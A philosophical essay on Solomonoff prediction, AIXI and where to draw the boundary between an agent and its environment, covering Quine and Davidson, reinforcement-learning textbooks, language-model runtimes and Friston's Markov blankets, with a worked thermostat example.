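Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, presents the idea for an agent that only watches a sequence of 0s and 1s. Choose a universal Turing machine U, one that can run any program. The Solomonoff prior of a finite sequence x is:

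M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over the programs q that make U print a sequence starting with x

Here ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, and the sum leaves out any program that extends another program in the sum. If we chose U's input bits by tossing a fair coin, a given program of length ℓ would come up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so M(x) is the probability that random input produces x. A sequence has a high prior if a short program or many programs produce it. Given x, the probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(x1) / M(x).

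Suppose that after ten 0s only two programs remain, one of 10 bits that prints 0s for ever and one of 16 bits that prints ten 0s and then switches to 1s. The odds are 2⁶ to 1, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 64/65, or about 0.985. (In reality infinitely many programs remain, and some of them never print an eleventh symbol. The probabilities for 0 and 1 can therefore sum to less than 1. Neth describes two ways to deal with this, which are to rescale them or to count the shortfall as the probability that the sequence ends.)

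For an agent that also acts, the programs receive its actions and return percepts. Up to a constant factor, adding up the programs gives the same result as a weighted mixture of environments:

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ_ν w_ν × ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ)

The sum includes every environment, random or deterministic, whose probabilities a program can compute. Each environment ν has weight w_ν = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities.

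### Why do the predictions converge?

Let μ be the true environment and w its weight in the mixture ξ. The other terms in the mixture are nonnegative, so ξ assigns every history of percepts at least w times the probability that μ assigns it. The ratio μ/ξ therefore never exceeds 1/w, however long the history becomes.

This ratio is a product with one factor for each cycle, which is the probability of the percept that arrived under μ divided by its probability under ξ. The logarithm of the ratio is a sum that never exceeds log₂(1/w). If μ is the true environment, the expected value of each term is zero when the two predictions agree and positive otherwise. Since the total of these expected values is bounded, they must shrink towards zero over infinitely many cycles, so the predictions of ξ approach those of μ.

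If the true environment has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, its total expected advantage over the mixture is at most 10 bits. With two possible percepts, the mixture's predicted probabilities are then off by more than 0.1 in fewer than 350 cycles on average, however long the interaction runs. The result requires the true environment's weight w to be positive, a condition known as the grain of truth, but the weights don't have to favour simple environments. If they do, the bound is smaller when the true environment is simpler.

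The same inequality supports a weaker claim that requires no assumption about what produces the data. On any sequence, the mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of a member with weight w by at most log₂(1/w). Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, distinguishes the two ideals behind these claims. A universally reliable method does almost as well as if one knew what was producing the data, which requires the world to be computable. A universally optimal method does almost as well as any other method. Optimality does not require a computable world, but the inequality guarantees it only relative to the methods in the mixture.

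Neither claim concerns hidden states. If two programs simulate quite different worlds but return the same percepts for every sequence of actions, the data never change their relative weights. The shorter program keeps the higher weight that the simplicity prior gave it before the first percept arrived. Solomonoff's convergence result concerns percepts, so an agent could predict them perfectly while giving most of its credence to the wrong world.

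### The choice of machine, and the dilemma

Program length depends on the machine. On a less natural machine, the program that switches to 1s might take 10 bits and the one that prints only 0s might take 16, so the probability that the eleventh symbol is 0 would be 1/65. Neth compares this with Nelson Goodman's riddle about emeralds, which asks why we should expect the next emerald to be green and not "grue", meaning green if already observed and otherwise blue. In a language that treats "grue" as basic, "all emeralds are grue" is a simpler hypothesis than "all emeralds are green".

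Defenders reply that the difference fades as data accumulate. One universal machine can simulate another with a program of some fixed length c, so the two priors never differ by more than a constant factor. Each prior therefore satisfies the inequality above with respect to the other, and their predictions almost surely converge. But c may be large compared with the data anyone will ever have, and long-run convergence doesn't determine the predictions after ten 0s.

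The prior is also uncomputable. Computing M(x) requires knowing which programs eventually print x, and no general procedure can determine whether a program that has printed nothing so far ever will. One can run more programs for longer and add the weight of each one that prints x. This total rises towards M(x), but one can't know how far below M(x) it still is. Solomonoff accepted this and called his measure a "gold standard" that practical methods should approximate.

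Neth argues that the two replies don't fit together. A proof by Hilary Putnam shows how to build a sequence that any given computable approximation fails to predict. Each next symbol is 1 if the approximation gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. The sequence is computable because the approximation is. But the approximation never gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half, so it gives the whole sequence probability zero.

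Another approximation will have a different blind spot, so the two may disagree about which sequences have probability zero. The theorem that made the ideal priors converge then no longer applies. Neth cites Nielsen and Stewart's result that, in such cases, at least one of the priors gives positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence. Requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences would be a substantive assumption about the world, which Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid.

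A defender can say that the ideal prior is the agent's real credence and that the approximations are only tools for reporting it. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma, but doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, since nothing it does could represent one. I think this doubt is justified if credences are meant to explain an agent's behavior. If they only set a standard for evaluating the agent, the defender can keep the ideal prior, but must give up the claim that every good approximation eventually reaches the same predictions.

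### AIXI

AIXI is Hutter's agent that acts on Solomonoff's prior. In each percept eₖ it receives a reward rₖ, and in cycle t, with a horizon at cycle m, it chooses:

aₜ = argmax[aₜ] Σ[eₜ] … max[aₘ] Σ[eₘ] (rₜ + … + rₘ) × Σ[q] 2^(−ℓ(q))

The square brackets show what each operation ranges over. It is easiest to read the formula from right to left:

- The last sum covers every program q that returns the percepts e₁…eₘ when U runs it on the actions a₁…aₘ. Programs that conflict with the history so far drop out, which is how AIXI learns.
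- The bracket (rₜ + … + rₘ) is the total reward from now until the horizon.
- Each Σ over a percept averages over what the environment might return, and each max picks the best action once AIXI has seen the percepts before it. The two alternate because AIXI will be able to react to what it sees.
- The argmax returns the first action of the best plan. AIXI takes it, receives a percept and calculates again.

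Suppose two programs remain, of 10 and 12 bits, with normalised weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Leaving the heater off earns a reward of 3 under both. Turning it on earns 0 under the shorter program and 10 under the longer one. With one cycle left, off is worth 3 and on is worth 2, so AIXI leaves the heater off. With two cycles left, turning it on first reveals which program is right. If the shorter program is right, AIXI earns 0, then switches the heater off and earns 3. If the longer one is right, it leaves the heater on and earns 10 twice. The expected total is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 20 = 6.4, compared with 6 for leaving the heater off both times. AIXI therefore experiments, even though its formula has no separate reward for curiosity. The same happens in a POMDP, where a single calculation accounts for both what an action changes and what it reveals.

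### What AIXI never finds out

The convergence proof covers only the percepts that follow the actions AIXI actually takes. Suppose AIXI has credence 0.9 that turning the heater on will permanently end all reward, and 0.1 that it will earn 10 per cycle. Leaving the heater off earns 3 per cycle under both hypotheses. Over ten cycles, the expected reward is 30 for leaving it off and 0.1 × 100 = 10 for turning it on, so AIXI leaves it off. Both hypotheses predict the rewards of 3 that follow, so the credences stay at 0.9 and 0.1. If the second hypothesis is true, AIXI predicts every percept correctly but earns 30 when it could have earned 100.

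Leike shows that an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior can make AIXI misbehave drastically. A prior he calls "dogmatic" puts high weight on an environment that punishes any departure from a given policy, and AIXI then sticks to that policy as long as it earns some reward. AIXI's prior comes from a universal machine, and some choices of machine produce a dogmatic prior. With more data, the choice of machine matters less for a predictor that only watches, but it can still matter for an agent whose actions determine which data it gets. Leike also finds that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. He concludes that this undermines all existing optimality claims for AIXI.

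His alternative keeps the mixture but changes how the agent acts on it. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current credences, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. In the heater example, it would sooner or later draw the environment that gives a reward of 10, turn the heater on and find out. Leike proves that the expected reward of this agent converges to that of the optimal policy. However, this guarantee compares policies only from the current history onwards. If the heater does end all reward, the agent still meets the standard after switching it on, because by then no policy can do better. To bound the reward lost over the agent's whole life, Leike has to assume that the environment allows it to recover from mistakes.

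AIXI is also further from being computable than Solomonoff's prior. Leike proves that no procedure settles on AIXI's action in every case, even if it may revise its answer any finite number of times. Such procedures do exist for agents whose expected reward is within any chosen margin of AIXI's. The environments in the mixture are all computable, so none can contain AIXI itself.

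## Where should the boundary between agent and environment be drawn?

The models so far all start from a percept that has already arrived, but a physical signal reaches an agent in stages. In the room, cold air chills the sensor, the sensor changes the voltage on a cable, and a circuit turns the voltage into a value that the control unit's program reads. When a person sees a rabbit, light from the rabbit reaches the eye, receptors in the retina fire, and signals travel along the optic nerve. A modeller could say that the input begins at any of these stages, in which case everything before that point belongs to the environment and everything after it to the agent.

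The choice of boundary affects whether the agent's beliefs are correct, because moving the boundary outward turns noise in the input into errors by the agent. The control unit's sensor has so far counted as part of the environment, so a credence of 0.8 in cold is the right response to a "cold" reading. If the sensor is instead part of the agent, the input is the temperature itself. An agent that conditionalized on that input would be certain the room was cold, so a credence of 0.8 would be a mistake.

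### The rabbit or the retina

As Bergström explains in *Davidson's objections to Quine's empiricism*, Quine started from the sensory receptors to explain both meaning and evidence. He defined the "stimulus meaning" of a simple sentence such as "It's raining", for a given person, as the range of stimulations of these receptors that would lead the person to agree or disagree with the sentence. The philosopher Donald Davidson called this a proximal theory and preferred a distal theory, which ties meaning and evidence to the objects and events that sentences are about, such as a rabbit running past.

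Two people who watch the same rabbit share a distal stimulus, but they cannot share a proximal one, because each has their own receptors. Stimulus meanings are therefore private, and a proximal theory has to explain how two people can mean the same thing by "rabbit". Bergström suggests that a sentence's meaning for a person is their disposition to agree or disagree with it on various occasions. Stimulations produce this disposition, but two people with different receptors can share it.

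Suppose two control units are in the same cold room, each with its own sensor. On the distal view, they always have the same input, whereas on the proximal view their inputs are their readings, which differ 32 per cent of the time. If they exchange readings and both are "cold", the odds in favour of cold rise from even to 16 to 1. But if both units share a single sensor, the second report adds nothing and the odds are only 4 to 1. Only the proximal description represents this difference in the inputs, because on the distal view the input is the cold room in both cases.

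In his main objection, Davidson imagined two people whose receptors fire in the same patterns but in response to different things. According to Greimann (2005), he argued that on the proximal view an interpreter could understand a speaker correctly and still find the speaker massively mistaken. Suppose someone crosses the wires of the second unit's sensor, so that a warm room usually produces "cold". On the proximal view, "cold" means the same in both units, so the second unit is usually wrong. On the distal view, "cold" in the second unit means that the room is warm, so the unit is usually right. As the swapped models of the room showed, the unit's readings can't determine which interpretation is correct. Davidson decides by looking at what causes the readings, which an outside interpreter can do but the unit can't.

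Defenders of the distal view have to specify which cause counts, since the causes of a rabbit sighting go back much further than the rabbit. Davidson chose the cause that is salient to speakers and their interpreters. Bergström adds that yesterday's rain and today's are different events, so the distal view seems to imply that "It's raining" changes its meaning from one day to the next.

Quine replied that "my position in semantics is as distal as his", and that he had identified stimuli with nerve activity for a different purpose, his theory of evidence. Vilardo (2025), in *Between the Proximal and the Distal*, also finds externalist steps in Quine's early account of meaning. If meaning and evidence can start at different places, much of the disagreement disappears. A rule for revising beliefs needs a proximal input, because an agent can respond to a distant object only through differences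 that reach it. But that input could still be placed at the sense organ, the nerve or the variable in the program.

### The limit of control

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), a textbook on agents that learn from rewards, treats anything the agent can't change arbitrarily as part of its environment. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the boundary at the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge. A Rubik's cube is therefore part of the environment even for someone who knows exactly how it works, because that person may still be unable to solve it.

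This rule usually places the boundary inside the body. A robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment, as do an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. So does the reward signal, even if something inside the body computes it, because the reward defines the agent's task, and an agent that could set its own reward would have nothing to learn. The control unit can send the command "on" but can't make a jammed switch move, so strictly speaking its action is the command, not the setting of the switch.

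The rule works for a theory of choice but is less suitable for a theory of belief. A unit that follows Bayes' rule can't set its credence arbitrarily, because the prior, the sensor model and the reading determine it. Taken literally, the boundary rule therefore puts the unit's stored estimate outside the agent. Sutton and Barto allow for this, since they say the states an agent faces can be mental, such as being unsure where an object is. In Kaelbling and colleagues' design, where a state estimator passes a belief state to a policy, only the policy would count as the agent. The estimator, which is the part a theory of belief is about, would fall outside it.

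The rule also gives different answers for different choices of action. In an exercise, Sutton and Barto ask where to draw the line for someone driving a car. The actions could be movements of the steering wheel and pedals, the forces that turn the tyres, twitches of the driver's muscles or choices of destination. They also ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these. In practice, they say, selecting the states, actions and rewards determines the boundary. A modeller who chooses steering movements as actions has already assumed that the driver's arms will move as intended. Gupta (2024) adds in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment.

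*Agents and Environments*, a chapter of another textbook, draws two boundaries, one between the agent and its environment and one between the agent's two parts, its body and its controller. Stimuli such as light and sound cross the outer boundary, and the body's sensors convert them into percepts, which cross the inner boundary to the controller.

### What changes when only the boundary moves?

In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) considers a program that learns to play video games. The program shrinks each high-resolution screen image before passing it to a neural network. We can treat the shrinking as part of the environment, which then supplies small images, or as part of the agent, which then receives large ones. The program makes the same moves either way.

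But some quantities that researchers use to describe the program do change, including the optimal value function. For each input and action, this function gives the total reward the agent can expect if it takes the action and then behaves as well as possible. How well it can behave depends on the inputs it receives. Suppose again that the correct heater setting is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. If the control unit's sensor is part of the environment, the best policy follows the reading and is worth 8. If the sensor is part of the agent, the best policy responds to the temperature itself and is worth 10. A unit that follows its readings earns 8 under both descriptions but is optimal only under the first. Jiang shows more generally that the expected reward of a fixed policy doesn't depend on the boundary, since one can estimate it by running the policy and averaging the results. The optimal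 policy and its value do depend on the boundary.

This affects the guarantees researchers prove for learning algorithms. Many of these proofs assume that the algorithm can represent the true value function, at least approximately. In Jiang's smallest example, an agent faces one of two equally likely contexts, A and B. Its only action earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The algorithm chooses the candidate function that best fits the observed rewards, but its only candidate predicts 0.5 in both contexts.

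Now suppose that the environment includes a step that removes the difference between A and B. The agent faces a single context, in which the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability. The candidate still predicts 0.5, and the algorithm can't tell the two situations apart. A standard guarantee for the value of the learned policy is:

value ≥ v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx))

Here v* is the optimal value, which is 0.5 under both boundaries because there is only one action. C measures how well the data cover the available actions, and is 1 in this example. ε is the error left after fitting, which we can set to 0. ε_approx is the average squared difference between the true expected rewards and the best candidate's predictions.

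| | Two contexts | One context |
|---|---|---|
| True expected reward | 1 in A, 0 in B | 0.5 |
| Candidate's prediction | 0.5 in both | 0.5 |
| ε_approx | 0.25 | 0 |
| Guaranteed value | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Actual value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The guarantee of −0.5 is useless because no reward in the example is below 0. The guarantee is worse with two contexts only because the analysis compares the candidate with the truth in each context separately, not because two contexts are harder for the algorithm.

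Jiang avoids this by stating his assumptions only in terms of the candidates' predictions, averaged over data that the agent could naturally generate. These predictions are the same numbers wherever the boundary is. He calls a candidate f* valid if it meets two conditions:

- Under every policy that the algorithm might derive from its candidates, the average prediction of f* equals the average reward.
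- The average squared error of any other candidate f exceeds that of f* by the average squared difference between f and f*.

The first condition requires f* to be right on average, but not in each context. The single candidate in the example meets it, because the average reward is 0.5. The second condition ensures that the algorithm can find f*. Jiang shows why it is needed with another example, in which both contexts have a reward of 0.5. One candidate predicts 1 in A and 0 in B, and a second predicts 0.6 in both. Only the first candidate is right on average, but its squared error is 0.25 and the second's is 0.01, so the algorithm chooses the second.

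If a valid f* exists and the data cover the candidates well enough, the learned policy's value is at most 2√(Cε) below that of the policy derived from f*. In the two-context example, this guarantees a value of 0.5 under either boundary. Jiang extends the result to fitted Q-iteration, an algorithm for tasks with many steps. The algorithm repeatedly fits its predictions to the latest reward plus the predicted value of what comes next. He doesn't advocate abandoning boundary-dependent analyses, which make stronger assumptions and are easier to work with.

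A modeller can even place the boundary so that nothing in the environment happens at random. The initial state then includes the outcome of every future chance event, much as Savage's states included whether the sensor was right. The optimal policy is then that of an agent that sees all these outcomes in advance, and Jiang shows that imitating it can be useless. Suppose a task ends with a bet on a coin, and good play earlier makes the coin more likely to land heads. An expert that can see how the coin will land always wins the bet, so it has no reason to play well earlier. A learner that can't see how the coin will land gains nothing by imitating the expert's earlier moves.

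Ordinary data may not reveal whether such hidden outcomes exist. If every context occurs only once, rewards that depend on a coin toss look the same as rewards that the context fully determines. Repeating the same context several times would reveal the difference, but this is usually possible only in a simulation.

### Sticks, notebooks and trails

The boundary can also lie outside the body. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) mentions the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick. Whether the stick is part of the agent depends on what the person is doing. We can say that the input begins at the tip of the stick if they are using it to feel for steps in the dark, and at their fingers if they are examining the stick itself.

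In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers applied a similar idea to memory. Inga remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries and automatically trusts. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

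If the notebook is outside the agent, reading it gives Otto a percept, and his credence in the address should rise. If it is inside, he is retrieving a belief he already had. Suppose someone secretly changes the address. Otto receives a misleading percept if the notebook is outside him, and a good sensor model would allow for that. But if the notebook is inside him, one of his beliefs has changed without any percept, which a dualistic model can't represent. A brain injury could change Inga's memory in the same way, and few people would conclude that her memory is outside her, so this problem is a weak reason to place the notebook outside Otto.

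In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) study how the environment can reduce the memory an agent needs. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some other observation occurred earlier. For example, a reader who finds a folded page corner knows that she previously saw it unfolded. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, one can remove an observation from that history without losing information about the next observation.

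In the experiments, simulated agents learned to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. Some could see the shortest path to it, and others saw only visual noise. The simplest agents calculated the value of each action as a weighted sum of pixels. Among these, agents that could see the path and had 16 weights per action earned more reward than agents that could not see it and had 64. Agents with fewer than 256 weights could not reach the goal without seeing the path.

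This shows that a helpful environment can make up for a smaller agent, but it is weak evidence that the path served as memory. The researchers drew the shortest path, so it gave the agents information they had never had, more like a signpost than Otto's notebook. In a closer test, the agents left a fading trail as they moved, and the researchers found statistically significant evidence at only one size, 256 weights per action.

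The control unit could similarly use its environment by keeping its tally of readings with pegs on a board it can see. Its program would then need no internal memory, because each percept would include the tally. Martin and colleagues call this kind of effect externalized memory, but their model keeps the path outside the agent. Even the camera counts as part of the environment. One can therefore accept that a notebook serves as memory without moving the boundary to include it.

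### Language-model agents

A language model produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to software called a runtime. The runtime writes the model's prompts, stores its notes, carries out the actions specified in its output (such as web searches) and applies rules about what is permitted and when to stop. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) calls the interface between the learned model and the runtime the "Cartesian cut".

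The boundary discussed so far separates an agent from its world, while the Cartesian cut divides what most users would call the agent. The name refers to Descartes's division of mind and body, but the paper makes no metaphysical claim. The cut doesn't imply dualism either, since the model and the runtime are both programs that run on computers in the world.

We can still use the cut as an agent-environment boundary. If the agent is the model alone, its percepts are prompts, its actions are pieces of text, and it receives its stored notes as percepts. If the agent is the model and the runtime together, its percepts include search results, its actions include searches, and the notes are part of its internal state. By Sutton and Barto's rule, the first description fits better when the model can't change its permissions or stopping rules.

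According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, small changes to a prompt's format can change how a model behaves on the same task. These changes alter the agent's percepts if the agent is the model alone, but they alter the agent itself if it includes the runtime. The paper also warns that poor tools or interfaces can make a model seem less capable than it is. A test of the whole system therefore does not measure the ability of the model alone.

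The boundary can also weaken while the interface stays in place. When developers train a model on the results of using tools over many steps, it can learn when to stop, what to store and how to recover from mistakes, so these functions move from the runtime into the model. In a language-model agent, the functions outside the model may include memory, the selection of actions and the connection to the outside world, whereas Otto kept only a store of facts outside his body.

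### Does a choice of boundary have to be arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system is an agent depends on a "reference frame", a set of four choices, which they illustrate with a thermostat. We have to choose where the thermostat's boundary lies and which variables to use in judging whether it is the source of its own actions. We also have to choose what counts as having a goal, because even a broken thermostat that always sets 20 degrees could have that as its goal. The fourth choice is what counts as adapting. A thermostat that always gives the same output for the same input could be called adaptive because its output changes with its input, or fixed because the rule it follows never changes.

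Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but agency can depend on a choice without that choice being arbitrary. A car's speed depends on the frame of reference, and a police officer has a good reason to measure it relative to the road. Physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames, whereas Abel and colleagues leave the mathematics of their frames to future work. Jiang supplies a small part of that mathematics by showing which quantities stay the same when the boundary moves.

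Abel and colleagues themselves call some boundaries and causal variables "plausible", which suggests that some frames are better than others. One possible way to choose between frames starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that we should treat a system as an agent when doing so is useful. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power could make this precise. For example, saying that a working thermostat aims for 20 degrees lets us predict what it will do when someone opens a window, but saying that a rock aims to roll downhill adds nothing to what we can already predict from gravity.

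Usefulness can also select a boundary. An engineer deciding whether to replace the control unit's sensor should treat the sensor as part of the environment, because the unit's rule can then stay the same while a perfect sensor raises its value from 8 to 10. A homeowner comparing complete thermostats should include the sensor in the agent, because only the temperature and the heating matter. Each choice has a good reason once the question is clear, but the questions differ, so usefulness doesn't select a single boundary for every purpose. Sometimes two boundaries are equally useful, as they may be for the step that shrinks the game screen. The choice is then arbitrary, but it does no harm as long as nobody compares optimal values between the two descriptions.

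Physics also limits which boundaries can be useful. *Agency in Physics* (Rovelli, 2020) defines an agent as a system whose physical links are ignored in a particular description. For example, a gas may heat up under compression because a person pushes a piston or because wind drives air down a mountain. A physicist describing only the gas can treat either the person or the wind as an agent, because the reasons for the push don't matter to that description.

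For Rovelli, the boundary is therefore part of the description. But what the description includes must be almost enough to predict what happens next, except where the agent acts. Whether it is enough depends on the system. If we drew the boundary through the middle of the control unit's memory, for example, every calculation would cross it many times, and we couldn't predict either side without the details of the other. Researchers who look for boundaries using Markov blankets or causal models hope that such facts can identify the right boundary as well as rule out bad ones.

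## Can a boundary be found in a system's dynamics?

Suppose we have a recording of how every part of the room changes over time, from the air to the transistors in the control unit, but the parts aren't labeled. Could we work out from the recording alone which parts make up the control unit? The best-known attempt to answer questions like this uses Markov blankets.

Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 for networks of random variables. A Markov blanket of a set of variables Z is a set of other variables, B, that makes Z statistically independent of everything else, S, once we know B:

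P(S, Z | B) = P(S | B) × P(Z | B)

If the network has no loops and its arrows run from causes to effects, then the direct causes of Z, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects together form a blanket. Clark's *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* explains that to predict Z, we need to know only its blanket. A set can have several blankets, and Pearl called a blanket a Markov boundary if we can't shrink it any further.

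Suppose the room is equally likely to be cold or warm, the sensor is right with probability 0.8, and the control unit's stored estimate copies the reading with probability 0.9 and otherwise records the opposite. If we see only that the estimate is "cold", our credence that the room is cold should be 0.74. But if we know that the reading was "warm", our credence should be 0.2 whatever the estimate is, because the room can affect the estimate only through the reading. The reading is therefore a Markov blanket between the estimate and the room.

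Now suppose cold also acts on the chip directly, setting the estimate to "cold" in half of all cold cases. In a cold room with a "warm" reading, the estimate is "cold" with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, compared with 0.1 in a warm room. Weighting these by 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.11 and 0.08, so the probability of cold is 0.11 / 0.19, or about 0.58.

| What we know | Probability of cold, sealed chip | Probability of cold, leaky chip |
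|---|---|---|
| Reading "warm", estimate "warm" | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| Reading "warm", estimate "cold" | 0.2 | 0.58 |

With the leaky chip, the sensor no longer screens off the room. The dualistic model assumes that all influence passes through the agent's channels, and here the data could show that this assumption is false.

### Friston's use of blankets

The neuroscientist Karl Friston made Markov blankets part of a general theory of living things, the free energy principle. The theory divides the blanket between a system's internal and external states into sensory states and active states. According to *Answering Schrödinger's question*, internal states cannot influence sensory states, and external states cannot influence active states. In the room, the reading is a sensory state and the command to the switch is an active one. *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics*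 gives two examples: sensory receptors and muscles separate a brain from external objects, and a bacterium's membrane and actin filaments separate its interior from its surroundings.

Friston's most ambitious claim is that we can interpret the internal states of any such system as beliefs about the external ones. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) argues for this in two steps. The argument applies to systems in a nonequilibrium steady state, meaning that their long-run statistics stay constant even though something keeps driving them.

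The first step is to describe how such a system moves. It tends to drift towards more probable states, and it also circulates among states without changing their long-run probabilities. If the system has a blanket and certain parts of this circulation are absent, the average motion of its internal and active states depends only on the internal, active and sensory states, not on the external ones.

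The second step pairs internal states with probabilities of external states. Each blanket state has a typical internal state and a probability distribution over external states, and Friston and his co-authors treat the typical internal state as encoding that distribution. In the room with the sealed chip, when the reading is "cold", the estimate is usually "cold" and the probability that the room is cold is 0.8. When the reading is "warm", the estimate is usually "warm" and that probability is 0.2. An observer can therefore interpret the estimate "cold" as a credence of 0.8 that the room is cold.

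This pairing doesn't require the chip to calculate anything. The surface of a brick in an outside wall separates the middle of the brick from the weather, and each surface temperature is paired with a typical temperature in the middle and a probability distribution over the weather. By the same reasoning, the middle of the brick encodes beliefs about the weather. Friston and colleagues might not object, since they apply the principle to any "thing" that reaches a steady state of this kind. But beliefs of this sort are much easier to have than credences that a decision maker uses to choose between acts.

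### Influences and statistics

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found that the literature used two different definitions of a blanket. One is about influences, and requires that external states never directly affect internal or active states and that internal states never directly affect external or sensory ones. The other is statistical, and requires internal and external states to be independent in the long run, given the sensory and active states at the same moment.

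They proved that neither definition implies the other, using linear systems with one variable of each kind. In one system, no direct influence connects inside and outside, but the two remain dependent even when we know the blanket's state. In another, weak direct influences connect them, but the numbers are chosen so that the two are independent once we know the blanket's state. So even if a recording passed the statistical test, some influence could still bypass the sensor.

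The control unit shows how a system can meet the first definition but not the second. Suppose the room's temperature doesn't change, the sealed chip receives a new reading each minute, and the estimate is still an imperfect copy of the previous minute's reading. If the current reading is "warm" and the estimate is "cold", the reading alone gives a probability of 0.2 that the room is cold. The estimate adds separate evidence from a minute ago, which raises the probability to about 0.42. The current reading is therefore not a blanket, even though everything the chip receives comes through the sensor. The estimate is a memory, and a memory is useful because it contains information about the world that the current input lacks.

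Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) argue in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* that, in general, correlations can spread past the interface between a system and its surroundings over time, because each side keeps traces of earlier exchanges. They compare this to the brain, where two regions can be active together without a direct anatomical connection. They then examine linear, noisy, weakly coupled systems, the simplest that could satisfy Friston's requirements, and find that the statistical blanket and the restrictions on circulation hold only for a very narrow range of parameters. Systems in this range need a symmetry between perception and action that they consider highly unusual for living things.

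Friston and colleagues had replied to Biehl, Pollock and Kanai that some of their observations were correct but that "none confound" the principle. They accepted that the two definitions generally differ, said that the principle applies only where both hold, and acknowledged that early formulations hadn't made this explicit. This answers the counterexamples by narrowing the principle's scope. If Aguilera and colleagues are right, the principle applies to few systems even among simple ones, so one can't assume that it applies to a cell or a brain.

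In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) responds to Aguilera and colleagues. He proposes applying the free energy principle to a system's whole path through time instead of its state at one moment. He calls their derivations largely correct and concedes that the state-based version is inappropriate for certain simple systems, but he conjectures that the path-based version will hold much more widely.

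Using paths restores the blanket in the room example. If we know the readings from both minutes, the estimate adds no information about the temperature. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) defines blankets this way. In its model, the inside and outside are independent given the blanket's path because neither directly influences the other, provided that they don't start out correlated. But a path of sensory and active states is nearly what earlier sections called a history, so a blanket over paths makes the dualistic assumption precise without explaining why a physical system would satisfy it.

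### Does the inside hold beliefs?

Suppose a system does have a blanket of both kinds. Friston's original argument, published in 2013, was that its internal states will appear to solve the problem of Bayesian inference. The argument uses a quantity called free energy:

F = −ln P(blanket and internal states) + D(q, p)

Here q is the belief that we attribute to an internal state, p is the correct distribution over external states given the rest of the system, and D(q, p) is the relative entropy between them. D is 0 when the belief is correct and positive otherwise. Suppose the reading is "warm", so the correct probability of cold is 0.2. If the chip holds an estimate that we interpret as a credence of 0.8 in cold, D is about 0.83. According to the argument, the internal and active states change in ways that reduce F, so D reaches its minimum and the belief matches the correct distribution.

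Biehl and colleagues object that a suitable q may not exist. They give examples of systems that meet both definitions of a blanket, but in which no assignment of beliefs to internal states lets us describe the motion in terms of F. If the belief may also depend on the blanket states, we can always make the description work by defining q as the correct distribution, but then the result is trivial.

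Even where a suitable q exists, the last step fails. The argument needs the slope of D to be zero as the internal and active states vary. If the slope is zero everywhere, D is constant in those directions, but it can be constant at any value, so Friston's conclusion that D had reached its minimum does not follow. Biehl and colleagues constructed an example in which the "beliefs" can be arbitrarily far from the correct distribution.

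Friston and colleagues call this observation unremarkable in itself, and use it to distinguish exact from approximate Bayesian inference. The distinction is sensible, but approximate inference should be approximately right, and the two definitions of a blanket don't limit the error.

Later versions of the principle avoid the problem by attributing the belief to the most likely internal state given the blanket, instead of the actual one. After a "warm" reading, the most likely estimate is "warm", which encodes a credence of 0.2. This is correct even in the one case in ten when the chip contains "cold". Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples don't apply to this version. But they point out that the most likely internal state depends only on the blanket, so anyone who knows the reading can work out the belief without examining the chip. It is then unclear why we should say that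 the chip holds the belief.

Aguilera and colleagues raise a separate problem about prediction. The principle describes how a system changes on average, over all the occasions when its blanket is in a given state, but what a particular system does next also depends on its past. Suppose two units both have a "warm" reading now, but one has just had ten "cold" readings and the other ten "warm" ones. If the units respond differently, the average may describe neither. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to the claim that organisms maximise fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what one animal will do. In the linear systems they studied, the free energy gradients were similarly uninformative about a system's specific trajectory.

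### A blanket in a model

The philosophers Bruineberg and Dołęga and their colleagues object to a different step: treating Markov blankets as physical boundaries between organisms and their surroundings, as Friston and his followers often do. For example, *Multiscale integration* describes a blanket as the "evidential or existential boundary" that sets a thing apart from everything else, and identifies a cell's blanket with its membrane. Pearl's blankets are a tool for reasoning about a model's variables, and *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022) argues that their mathematics can't justify treating them as physical boundaries without further philosophical assumptions.

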